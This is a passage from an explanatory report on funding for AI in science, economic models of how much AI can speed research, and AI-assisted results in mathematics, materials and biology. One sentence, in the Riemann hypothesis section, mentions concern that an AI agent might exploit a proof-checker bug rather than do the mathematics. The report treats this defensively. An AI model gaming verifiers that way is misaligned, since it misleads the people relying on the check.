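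Coding agents could make routine maintenance much cheaper. They are less likely to settle which statistical method a program should use, a question on which scientists may disagree. Fernando Pérez of the University of California, Berkeley, who advises the fund, says that scientific software contains a community's shared expertise about what counts as good science.

### Alzheimer's disease from five directions

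The OpenAI Foundation's first science programme focuses on one disease, Alzheimer's. In April 2026 the foundation was completing more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions, according to Trefethen in *AI for Alzheimer’s*. Companies and universities have tested over 100 Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials since 2000, and almost all of them failed or had unacceptable side effects. Trefethen attributes the failures to the disease's many causes, which include inherited risks, misfolded proteins and inflammation, and which interact over decades in an organ that is hard to study. He thinks AI suits the problem because it can combine many kinds of evidence, from patients' symptoms to drug screens.

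The programme starts with the causes of the disease. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, will expose organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human cells, to combinations of genetic and environmental risks. Its scientists will train a model on the results and use it to choose the next combinations, hoping to learn which of the many causes a drug should target. The Institute for Protein Design, led by the Nobel laureate David Baker, will use AI to design molecules against such targets, and neurologists at Mass General Brigham will help test the molecules in the laboratory.

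Another partner, EvE Bio, will produce open data on how drugs act. EvE Bio is a focused research organisation, a nonprofit set up like a start-up to make one dataset or tool in a fixed time, often about five years. Such projects are too large for a university laboratory, where students and junior researchers need papers of their own, and too unprofitable for a company. The fixed term keeps the team on its task, but somebody else must maintain the dataset after the organisation closes.

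The University of California, San Francisco will search for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of disease such as a protein in the blood. A good biomarker can show that a drug is slowing the damage well before a patient's memory tests change, and researchers can add it cheaply to trials of drugs for other diseases. The foundation also wants to test old treatments whose patents have expired, which companies have little reason to test because competitors can sell them too. Lithium orotate, for example, reversed signs of the disease and restored memory in mice, and some evidence suggests that a shingles vaccine may help.

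Testing old treatments depends least on AI, yet it might help patients soonest, because doctors already know a good deal about their safety. More things have to go right for the newly designed drugs to work. Organoids don't live through 70 years of ageing, so a cause that looks powerful in them may matter little in an old person's brain. If the earlier drugs failed because they attacked the wrong targets, a molecule that binds one of those targets more tightly will fail too. Trefethen expects AI-designed molecules to succeed more often over time, but he also expects negative results from some of the experiments. Spreading the money over five approaches limits the damage if one of them fails.

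### Open calls

Google.org announces broad subjects, lets researchers propose projects, and gives the winners money and engineering advice. Its latest call was limited to health and life sciences, environmental science, and crisis resilience. In October it gave $36 million to 17 organisations (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). The average award is about $2.1 million, slightly more than the $1.7 million average in the fund's first round.

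An open call can find good ideas that the foundation's staff wouldn't have thought of, in places they don't know. It also favors people who write good proposals, and 17 unrelated projects can't easily build on one another. The awards look small beside the talk of Nobel-level breakthroughs, and a typical one is about a twentieth of what UNC received for one dataset. A $2 million grant can pay a small team for a few years to build a tool or try out an idea, and the call will have done well if two or three of the 17 teams later attract much larger sums.

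### Research posts

Few scientists know enough about both machine learning and a field such as catalyst chemistry to see where machine learning could help. Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) describes a $70 million effort to train more of them by funding over 120 early-career positions in AI-assisted science. If all the money goes to the positions, that is about $580,000 each, enough for several years of a young researcher's salary and expenses.

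Empire AI, a consortium of public and private research institutions in New York that began in 2024, gives its members' scientists shared computers for AI. Simons Foundation's *Funding Opportunity Available for Empire AI Projects* (2026) offers another $6 million for two-year research programmes at Empire AI. Computers and posts support each other, since the computers are of little use without people who know what to run on them.

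Donors who pay for researchers risk losing them. AI companies pay far more than universities, and the researchers they want most are those best able to combine AI with a science. Others may finish their posts and find no permanent university job. Their training might still help science if they join a drug company, but the donors will have less say over what they study.

### Free access to AI

In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 subscriptions to Claude, its AI system. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), the standard version is free for a year and one with five times the usage limit costs $15 a month. Since May 2025 Anthropic has also given selected research projects free credits, which pay for heavier use. It had supported hundreds of projects by October 2026. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026)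 names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners in expanding the scheme.

Free access is the quickest kind of help to deliver, since a scientist can start using a subscription the same day, but it is also the easiest to lose. When the free year ends, a laboratory that has reorganised its work around the tool must pay for it, find another or go back to its old methods. The company that sells the tool benefits if the laboratory pays. The tool may also be of little help if the laboratory is short of computing power or has nobody who can check the output.

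Google.org is giving the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) $5 million over three years to try to fix those problems. Georgia Tech will build at least 15 AI tools that other institutions can reuse, fund 15 research projects, give technical help to about 30 more teams and train over 300 researchers (Georgia Tech, 2026). It will concentrate on institutions that have had little access to powerful computers. One aim is to make tools run on different computing systems, because a program written for one often fails on another. The targets all count activity, such as tools built and people trained, so meeting them would not show whether research had become faster.

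### What lasts when the models change

AlphaFold2 is about five years old and already has newer competitors. In May 2026 Biohub released a new system for predicting protein structures, along with an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted shapes, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). The experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank have kept their value because developers use them to train and check each new system. If the AI models of 2026 age as quickly as AlphaFold2, projects that produce experimental data will probably stay useful longer than projects that build models.

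| What the gift pays for | What remains once better models arrive | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | Measurements from which the next models can learn | Money to store and correct them |
| Blind contests | A trusted way to compare any two models | New secret measurements for each round |
| Shared software | Libraries that newer systems can also use | People to maintain them |
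| Disease programmes | Drug candidates, biomarkers and trial results | Publishing the failures too |
| Research posts | Scientists with decades of work ahead of them | Jobs that keep them in research |
| Tools built around one AI model | Very little, unless the tool can switch models | Planning for the switch from the start |
| Subscriptions and credits | The results obtained, and some practice in using AI | What each scientist did with the time |

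Data can become outdated too. In the early 2000s, biologists measured gene activity with chips that sequencing has largely replaced, and few people would now train a model on the chip data alone. A dataset lasts longest when it records something that won't need to be measured again, such as the shape of a protein. Biohub's spending on better instruments offers some protection, because a new way of seeing inside cells remains useful even if the first dataset made with it becomes outdated.

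Better models might also need less data. Mahajan and Trefethen note that AI systems can already recover hidden patterns in biology from incomplete evidence, "sometimes with astonishing efficiency". If this ability improves quickly, some expensive datasets will turn out to have been unnecessary. The foundation is betting that new observations will still be needed, and the UNC project shows why that is reasonable. The strength of a patient's immune reaction depends on that patient's own cells, and for most tumours nobody has measured it.

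The order in which a donor should spend also depends on how fast they expect AI to improve. Collecting tumours or growing cells takes years even with better software, so a donor who expects much stronger AI by 2030 has good reason to pay for data now and have them ready. That donor can leave AI subscriptions until later, since a dollar spent on AI tends to buy more each year. A donor who expects slow progress loses less by paying for access today, because the tools scientists learn to use will stay current for longer.

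Actual spending is closer to the first pattern. The programmes here with a published cost total roughly $860 million, excluding what Biohub's partners added in October. The OpenAI Foundation's data grants and Biohub's initiative account for nearly three-quarters of that, and the Alzheimer's programme will also produce open data. The posts in New York make up about 8%, and shared software a little over 2%.

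## How much could AI speed up research in principle?

If the steps of a project follow one another, a short formula gives the answer. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast. That part now takes s/k of the original time, the rest still takes 1 − s, and the whole project goes faster by

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of analysis and eight of experiments, and AI makes the analysis ten times as fast. The analysis then takes 0.2 years and the whole project takes 8.2, so the project is done about 1.22 times as fast. Even if AI did the analysis instantly, the project would still take eight years.

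Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. By the same formula, AI can double the pace of a project only if it speeds up more than half of the work or finishes exactly half of it instantly.

The formula treats a project as a fixed list of steps, but a laboratory that saves money on analysis can spend it on more experiments. Economists have built models that allow for this.

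### Benjamin Jones's model

The economist behind the "burden of knowledge", Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research towards any goal as a large set of tasks. The goal can be as narrow as the shape of one protein or as broad as a longer average life. His equation for the rate of progress is

Ż = ζ × Z^φ × [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ), with θ < 0.

Z measures the goal, such as how long people survive with a certain heart condition, and Ż is the speed at which it improves. Each task is a point j on a line from 0 to 1, r(j) is how much of that task the researchers get done, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The constant ζ sets the overall scale, and θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Past progress makes further progress easier if φ is positive and harder if φ is negative.

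The part in brackets is a kind of average, and θ determines which kind. With θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, in which brilliant work on one task makes up for poor work on another. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic average, which low values dominate. In a lecture transcribed by the San Francisco Fed (*Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026), Jones imagines a cancer project with a productivity of 1 at every task, then makes half the tasks infinitely productive. The harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, so the project goes only twice as fast, as Amdahl's law predicts.

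In the model, people or machines can do each task, and AI can either raise the share of tasks that machines do or make machines more productive at the tasks they already do. Jones thinks that anyone forecasting AI's effect on a field has to take a position on these two quantities and on θ.

He also uses the model to estimate what Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* calls the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. In the model, the return to a small improvement in AI equals the share of the research budget spent on machines. If that share is a third, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. Roughly two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to people. A third is a generous figure for machines, because the remaining third also has to cover buildings and materials.

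For a very large improvement, the model sets a ceiling:

maximum speed-up = (1 − m)^(−1/b), where b = θ ÷ (θ − 1).

Here m is the machines' share of the budget. With θ = −1 and m = 1/3, b is 1/2 and the ceiling is (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25. Amdahl's law would give a ceiling of only 1.5 for speeding up a third of the work. The laboratory in Jones's model gains that factor of 1.5 because the machine tasks no longer slow the work, and another 1.5 by spending its former machine budget on the remaining tasks. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges still does the rest, the ceiling drops to 1.44.

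### More tasks or better machines?

The maximum possible speed-up rises quickly once AI also takes over work that people do now. The table shows this maximum for infinitely productive machines, again with θ = −1 and a third of the budget initially spent on machines.

| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
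| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

The more research tasks AI can do, the less productive it needs to be to achieve a given speed-up. Jones calculates that a tenfold speed-up needs machines about 100 times as productive as today's if AI does 60% of the tasks humans now do, but only about 10 times as productive if it does 80%. If AI can do no more than about half, no level of intelligence would produce a tenfold speed-up. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall short of that in any field where people must still do most of their current tasks outside a computer.

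In pure mathematics and software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI could multiply progress enormously. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work, Jones expects a modest acceleration even from a superintelligence. He gives no figures for these fields but explains how to estimate them. A 2025 test called PaperBench split the work of reproducing 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, and the best AI system could do 21%. Results like this give a first estimate of the share of a field's tasks that AI can do, though each new generation of models makes them out of date.

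These are all initial speed-ups. If φ is below zero, the pace falls back as progress accumulates. Bloom and colleagues found that new ideas take more and more research effort to find, which suggests that AI's later effect on things like economic growth and computer chips would be smaller than its initial effect.

The choice of θ matters a great deal. The ceiling in the table's last row is 225, but it would be 3,375 with θ = −1/2 and 58 with θ = −2. The evidence for θ is indirect. In 2019 Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor compared the output of research teams with different members across hundreds of fields of science and invention, and found θ below zero in every field and close to −1 in the typical one. Their estimates describe how people's contributions combine with each other, and machines may combine with people differently. The model is much more useful for explaining why a tenfold speed-up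 is hard than for predicting how large the actual speed-up will be.

### Weak links in the production of ideas

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) reach a similar conclusion about whole economies in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call an essential task that holds back everything else a "weak link". They set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, at 0.3. That is a θ of about −2.3 in Benjamin Jones's notation, so their bottlenecks are stronger than his.

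In one hypothetical calculation, AI does half of the work people are now paid for, with infinite productivity. That work accounts for about a third of the economy, but total output rises by only 18%. This is the result if the people who used to do the work stay idle, and the gain would be larger if they moved to the remaining tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Firms therefore hand more tasks to machines, output grows, and more money goes into research. But new ideas also become harder to find. They assume, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, that each time the stock of ideas doubles, a unit of research produces only a quarter as many new ones.

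The speed of the cycle depends on how quickly the productivity gap between machines and people widens. In American private business, it has widened by about 3.6 percentage points a year since 1950. If that continues, economic growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without any acceleration. If the gap widens everywhere by 9.5 points a year, as it has in the computer industry, growth nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must stop being realistic before then.

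These dates are shaky because nobody has a record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate them. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap in private business could have been as small as 0.1 points a year. A more robust finding is that the United States would have lost most of its later productivity growth if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had. The loss was 87% in the main estimate and 57% in the most cautious one. As in Benjamin Jones's model, giving machines new tasks mattered more than making them better at old ones.

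### When AI chooses the experiments

AI can also shorten research by choosing better experiments, even if no step gets faster. A chemist looking for a molecule that binds to a faulty protein has far more candidates than anyone could test. If a molecule can either contain or lack each of 40 building blocks, there are more than a trillion combinations.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) work out how a sensible laboratory would test candidates. It would rank them by their predicted chance of success and start with the most promising. It would stop at the first success, or when the next candidate's chance of success multiplied by the value of a success is less than the cost of a test.

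As a made-up example, if a success is worth $10 million and a test costs $200,000, a candidate needs at least a 2% chance of success to be worth testing. A chemist's intuition might find four such candidates, with chances of 5%, 4%, 3% and 2%. If the laboratory tests them in that order and stops at the first success, it succeeds 13% of the time and runs 3.7 tests on average. An AI that predicts better might find four candidates with chances of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%. The laboratory would then succeed 33% of the time and run 3.2 tests on average.

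Better predictions also make each test more valuable, so a laboratory has more reason to invest in testing. Agrawal and colleagues warn that without that investment the gains from AI may not appear. If tests take hours rather than months, a laboratory can also run them one at a time, stop at a success and let the AI learn from every failure. When tests take months, it runs many at once and pays for all of them, even if the first would have succeeded. But switching requires a laboratory to invest in faster tests and reorganise its work, so a field may keep running slow tests in parallel even though fast ones in sequence would produce more discoveries. Agrawal and colleagues think governments may have to pay for the switch, and point to a large Canadian grant in 2023 for "self-driving" chemistry laboratories.

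In a later model, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, write the productivity of science as a product:

productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests.

The four terms are the chance that a team finds a question worth asking, how well it searches existing knowledge for an idea that answers it, the chance that a proposed design passes its test, and the number of tests each scientist can run. Because the terms are multiplied, doubling one doubles productivity, however low the others are. If AI made designs ten times as likely to work, science would be ten times as productive, with no ceiling on the gain.

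This is consistent with Amdahl's law because the two apply to different situations. The multiplication works because Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team always has enough scientists to test whatever it thinks of. If a laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, extra ideas only lengthen the queue. Better designs still help, because the laboratory needs fewer tests for each success. If AI does the analysis in the ten-year project ten times as fast and also picks experiments so well that half of them become unnecessary, the project takes 4.2 years, compared with 8.2 years from faster analysis alone, even though each remaining experiment is as slow as before.

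### Will the slow steps stay slow?

Many people who build AI expect much larger effects than these models allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives several reasons for the gap, using Jones and Tonetti's model as the example. In that model, new ideas improve work on all tasks according to one general rule, whereas real companies would have the strongest reason to work on whatever is slowing them down. It also has no digital workers. If a company can add AI workers as easily as it buys computers, the slow improvement of human labour matters much less. Coey adds that people often work with AI on a task, so better AI could speed up even the tasks that still need a person.

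Coey also doubts that data from the past several decades can be used to predict what AI will do, since many of the relevant developments are only a few years old. AI might, for instance, help scientists find and recombine earlier work, so that new ideas become harder to find more slowly than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey admits that it is far easier to suggest such changes than to model them.

People can also reorganise work around a cheap new resource. When factories first had electricity, many owners kept their old multi-storey buildings, which were designed around one central source of power. The large gains came once owners built low, spread-out factories with power at each machine. Agrawal and colleagues use this history to explain why their fast laboratories may take time to arrive. Amodei expects biologists to get around slow experiments in a similar way.

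Economists reply that powerful research tools are nothing new. Statistical software can do a calculation in seconds that would take a person a lifetime, but Benjamin Jones sees no sign that economists' understanding has sped up to match. In the San Francisco Fed lecture, he notes that a dollar buys about 10^17 times as much computing as it did five decades ago, while the economy's productivity has only tripled. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains the difference with an example from his own work. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

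However, systems such as Google's Co-Scientist now choose hypotheses as one of their jobs. Telescopes and statistical software have only ever done a narrow set of tasks, so their history supports the claim that narrow tools can speed up research only up to a limit. It is weaker evidence about a tool whose range of tasks keeps growing.

Both sides agree that slow tasks limit overall progress, and that this limit disappears if machines can eventually do every task. In that case, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model becomes explosive. They disagree about how fast the number of slow tasks will shrink. Jones and Tonetti project this from past automation, but Coey thinks AI has made that record a poor guide.

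Recent evidence favours Coey on tasks that consist of thinking. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgment will keep an advantage for about ten years, citing ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people solve easily by guessing a hidden rule. But that advantage can shrink quickly. By their own figures, leading models struggled to get 9% of the puzzles right in early 2024, and one system scored 87.5% by the end of the year. The organisers then made a harder set. By January 2026 the best system scored 54% on it, against about 60% for the average person.

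Physical experiments are harder to speed up. A robot can do a technician's work at the bench, but cells still take days to grow. Shortening that step requires a faster test that gives the same answer or a prediction good enough to replace the test, and nobody has shown that AI can quickly provide either for biology in general. Before new treatments reach patients, they must also go through clinical trials, which add years.

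### What a donor should pay for

In the ten-year project, perfect AI for analysis saves two years. A donor could save the same two years by paying for equipment that makes the experiments a third faster, or four years by paying to make them twice as fast. Faster analysis and faster experiments also reinforce each other. Speeding up analysis tenfold makes the project 1.22 times as fast, and doubling the speed of experiments makes it 1.67 times as fast. Doing both makes it 2.38 times as fast, which is more than 1.22 × 1.67 = 2.03.

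Costs can change which improvement a donor should buy first. Suppose the AI costs $50,000 and the faster experiments cost $5 million. The AI then saves a year of work for about $28,000, while the experiments cost $1.25 million for each year saved, so the donor should buy the AI first. After that, even a perfect AI could save only another 0.2 years on the analysis. Faster experiments save time at a rate of $250,000 for 0.2 years, so they would be a better purchase than any further improvement in the AI that cost more than that. These prices are invented, but a donor could make the same calculation for a real project by finding out how it spends its time and money.

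The best way to speed up research will differ between fields. In mathematics, stronger AI may be the best way to speed up the slow step. In biology, the models imply that money is better spent on measurements, instruments and testing capacity, such as the tumour data the OpenAI Foundation is buying from the University of North Carolina. Agrawal and colleagues also favour subsidies for tests that are less likely to succeed but teach the AI more, since the results, like the files on abandoned drugs, can help every laboratory that sees them.

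A gift does not have to bring a tenfold speed-up to be worthwhile. Benjamin Jones calculates that living standards would be about 15 times as high after 150 years if productivity grew 1.8% a year, and about 50 times as high if AI raised that growth to 2.6%.

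## What have AI systems discovered so far?

Benjamin Jones's model implies that AI should speed up mathematics more than most fields, and the results of 2026 fit that prediction. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a language model first solved a fairly famous open problem in May, when OpenAI's system resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. A colleague in Chicago had suggested the problem to him, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. By late November mathematicians working with AI had settled two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions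 that each carry a $1 million prize.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the points where the zeta function equals zero. It states that all these zeros, apart from a well-understood family, lie on the line where the real part of the input is 1/2. The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes below x can differ from the predicted number.

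Six weeks before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an OpenAI model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that this limits the error in the predicted number of primes up to x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14, which is not much use when there are only about 2.8 × 10^14 primes to count. The full hypothesis reduces the error to roughly x^(1/2), or 10^8.

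Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers checked it in about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem matched it exactly. Several proof-checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

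Two of those proof checkers come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains how he came to write one of them during the summer. AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

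Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards the matching setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested many of the decisive steps, some in parts of number theory that Alpöge does not know well. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He published only code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

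The checks show that the theorem is true without explaining why. Mathematicians had valued the problem largely because they expected a proof to need a new kind of mathematics, and they will have to extract any such ideas from the code. But the checking was very fast. On the same day, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released Masullo's draft proof, which was more than 900 pages long and written without AI. Readers reported problems within hours, and four days later mathematicians were still working through it.

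### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. In September OpenAI proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

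OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail who did what. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, staff assigned an unreleased model to all the problems that were still open. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of AI agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the others. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pass useful findings between groups.

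The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, and it found the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

In the version OpenAI proved, a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The official problem allows this, though Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof qualifies for the prize only through a "controversial loophole". The rumour was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had found a similar breakdown in fluids without viscosity. They had used several language models to complete a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who supplied the basic idea. In November Alpöge and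 Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, so OpenAI's millions may have brought the answer forward by only a few months. This is little evidence of how long mathematicians would have needed without AI, since both teams relied on it.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so people did little beyond choosing the questions. However, OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for the zeta-function result.

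The model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced something publishable on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but at that point nobody had confirmed that all the formal statements matched the original problems. That check still requires a person who understands both.

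Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000, not counting failed attempts. Each result took almost 11 attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, the true cost was between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still far less than a research grant.

Most announcements don't give enough information for this calculation. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success (Willison 2026). The research group Epoch AI makes the same complaint about AI companies in general. It tests each AI system on the same 68 open problems, with a default budget of $300 per problem, and anyone can inspect the code.

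### Elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Some curves have infinitely many solutions where x and y are both fractions, and the rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to generate them all. Finding 30 independent solutions proves that a curve has rank at least 30, and a computer can easily check them.

In 2006 the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ava Howell, an engineer at Anthropic, announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took only days to beat the record. Other searchers, many of them using AI, have since found thousands more curves at those ranks and three of rank at least 32.

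People contributed more to these discoveries than their speed suggests. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that every new curve came from a technique Elkies invented in 2006, which involves slicing a special surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who designs microchips, found several more surfaces of this kind. He estimates he and others have searched about 10^19 curves. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and the searchers say answering this would take an idea that no person or AI system has yet had.

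### Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by a system called GNoME. Unlike formal proofs, these predictions can't be verified by a proof checker. A neural network estimated the energy of each candidate, physics simulations checked the most promising ones, and the results were used to train the network further. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into other known compounds. By that definition, about 381,000 of the structures were stable, compared with about 48,000 stable crystals known before.

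The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the list in 2024. They found many small variations on known compounds, as well as more than 18,000 entries containing scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They saw little evidence of any compound that was new, credible and useful. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed out that laboratories elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, by the paper's count. Those matches show that the predictions are often right, but not that the list led anyone to a material, because the chemists who made those compounds were not working from it.

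The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tried to make predicted compounds. Its software chose recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a program identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The original 2023 paper reported that the lab made 41 of its 58 targets in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and their colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. In many of the predicted crystals, two metals occupy separate, regular positions. If the metals mix at random instead, the X-ray pattern can look very similar, and the software did not account for that possibility. The critics thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse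 the patterns better than the software, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. He has a good case on that narrower point, since the robots did carry out the syntheses unaided, but the claim to have found new materials depended on identifying the products, which was the weakest step.

A later project shows how hard that step remains. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, which generates crystal structures with requested properties, and used it to design materials with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen made one of the proposed materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 15% below the target. The two metals had again mixed at random. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that researchers had already described the mixed compound in 1972.

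### Hypotheses that survived an experiment

In October 2025, Google and Yale University announced one of the clearest examples of an AI discovery in biology. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few protein fragments for it to recognise. The researchers trained a language model on data about individual cells, then used it to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs and look for one that would increase this display only where interferon, an immune signal, was already present at a low level. The model identified silmitasertib, a drug that companies had developed for other uses.

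They then tested the prediction in a type of human cell that had not been in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect, but together they raised it by about 50%. The design is convincing because the model had predicted an interaction, and each drug given alone served as a control. The experiment used cells in a dish, so it does not yet show how the drugs would affect tumours in patients.

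The Stanford researcher Gary Peltz asked Google's Co-Scientist for drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. It suggested three types that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Peltz chose two other drugs from the literature, and his team tested all five on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the three AI suggestions reduced the scarring, and neither of Peltz's did. This comparison is rare and valuable, but five drugs are far too few to show whether Co-Scientist or Peltz chooses better. Earlier animal studies had already linked one of the successful types to less scarring, so Co-Scientist had probably found a neglected lead in the literature.

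A third case, from Imperial College London, shows how hard it is to tell a new idea from a retrieved one. José Penadés and his colleagues had spent years working out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had not yet published the answer. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the correct one, that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses. *New Scientist* later reported that a 2023 paper by the same team already contained a strong hint. Combining a hint with a question is still scientific work, but it is easier than starting from nothing.

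### Cheap and expensive checking

These fields differ largely because of how much time and work it takes to find out that an idea is wrong. An AI system can attempt thousands of proofs and discard every one that Lean rejects, without taking up anyone's time. To test a predicted crystal, a chemist has to make it. The A-Lab worked through 58 targets in 17 days, and at that pace it would need about 300 years to try the 381,000 crystals on the GNoME list. Each result would also need careful identification, the step that went wrong before. In biology, a successful test in cells only leads to a long process of further tests in animals and people, which AI-designed drugs are also going through.

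A published success shows that a system can do something at least once, but it gives little evidence of how often, because nobody has to report failures. Peltz disclosed the drug that didn't work, and Anthropic disclosed that one of Claude's earlier results on the zeta function was a by-product of a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. Most announcements, especially in biology, don't include the number of ideas the laboratory tried and dropped.

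Even a complete count of successes would not show that science had sped up, since some of the same discoveries might have come soon anyway. In mathematics, however, there are now enough results to show that researchers are clearly getting answers to their existing questions faster. The October release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list that AI systems compiled, and no earlier month comes close. Mathematicians may not be understanding mathematics any faster, because people still have to read the proofs. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes a profession divided between excitement and fear for peer review and graduate study. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on the major results.

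Materials science and biology have nothing comparable. Good laboratories can easily confirm a few hypotheses in an ordinary year. To find out whether Co-Scientist makes a laboratory faster, Peltz would need to test dozens of its suggestions against dozens of his own and count the months spent on each set's failures.

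## What do controlled tests show when researchers use AI?

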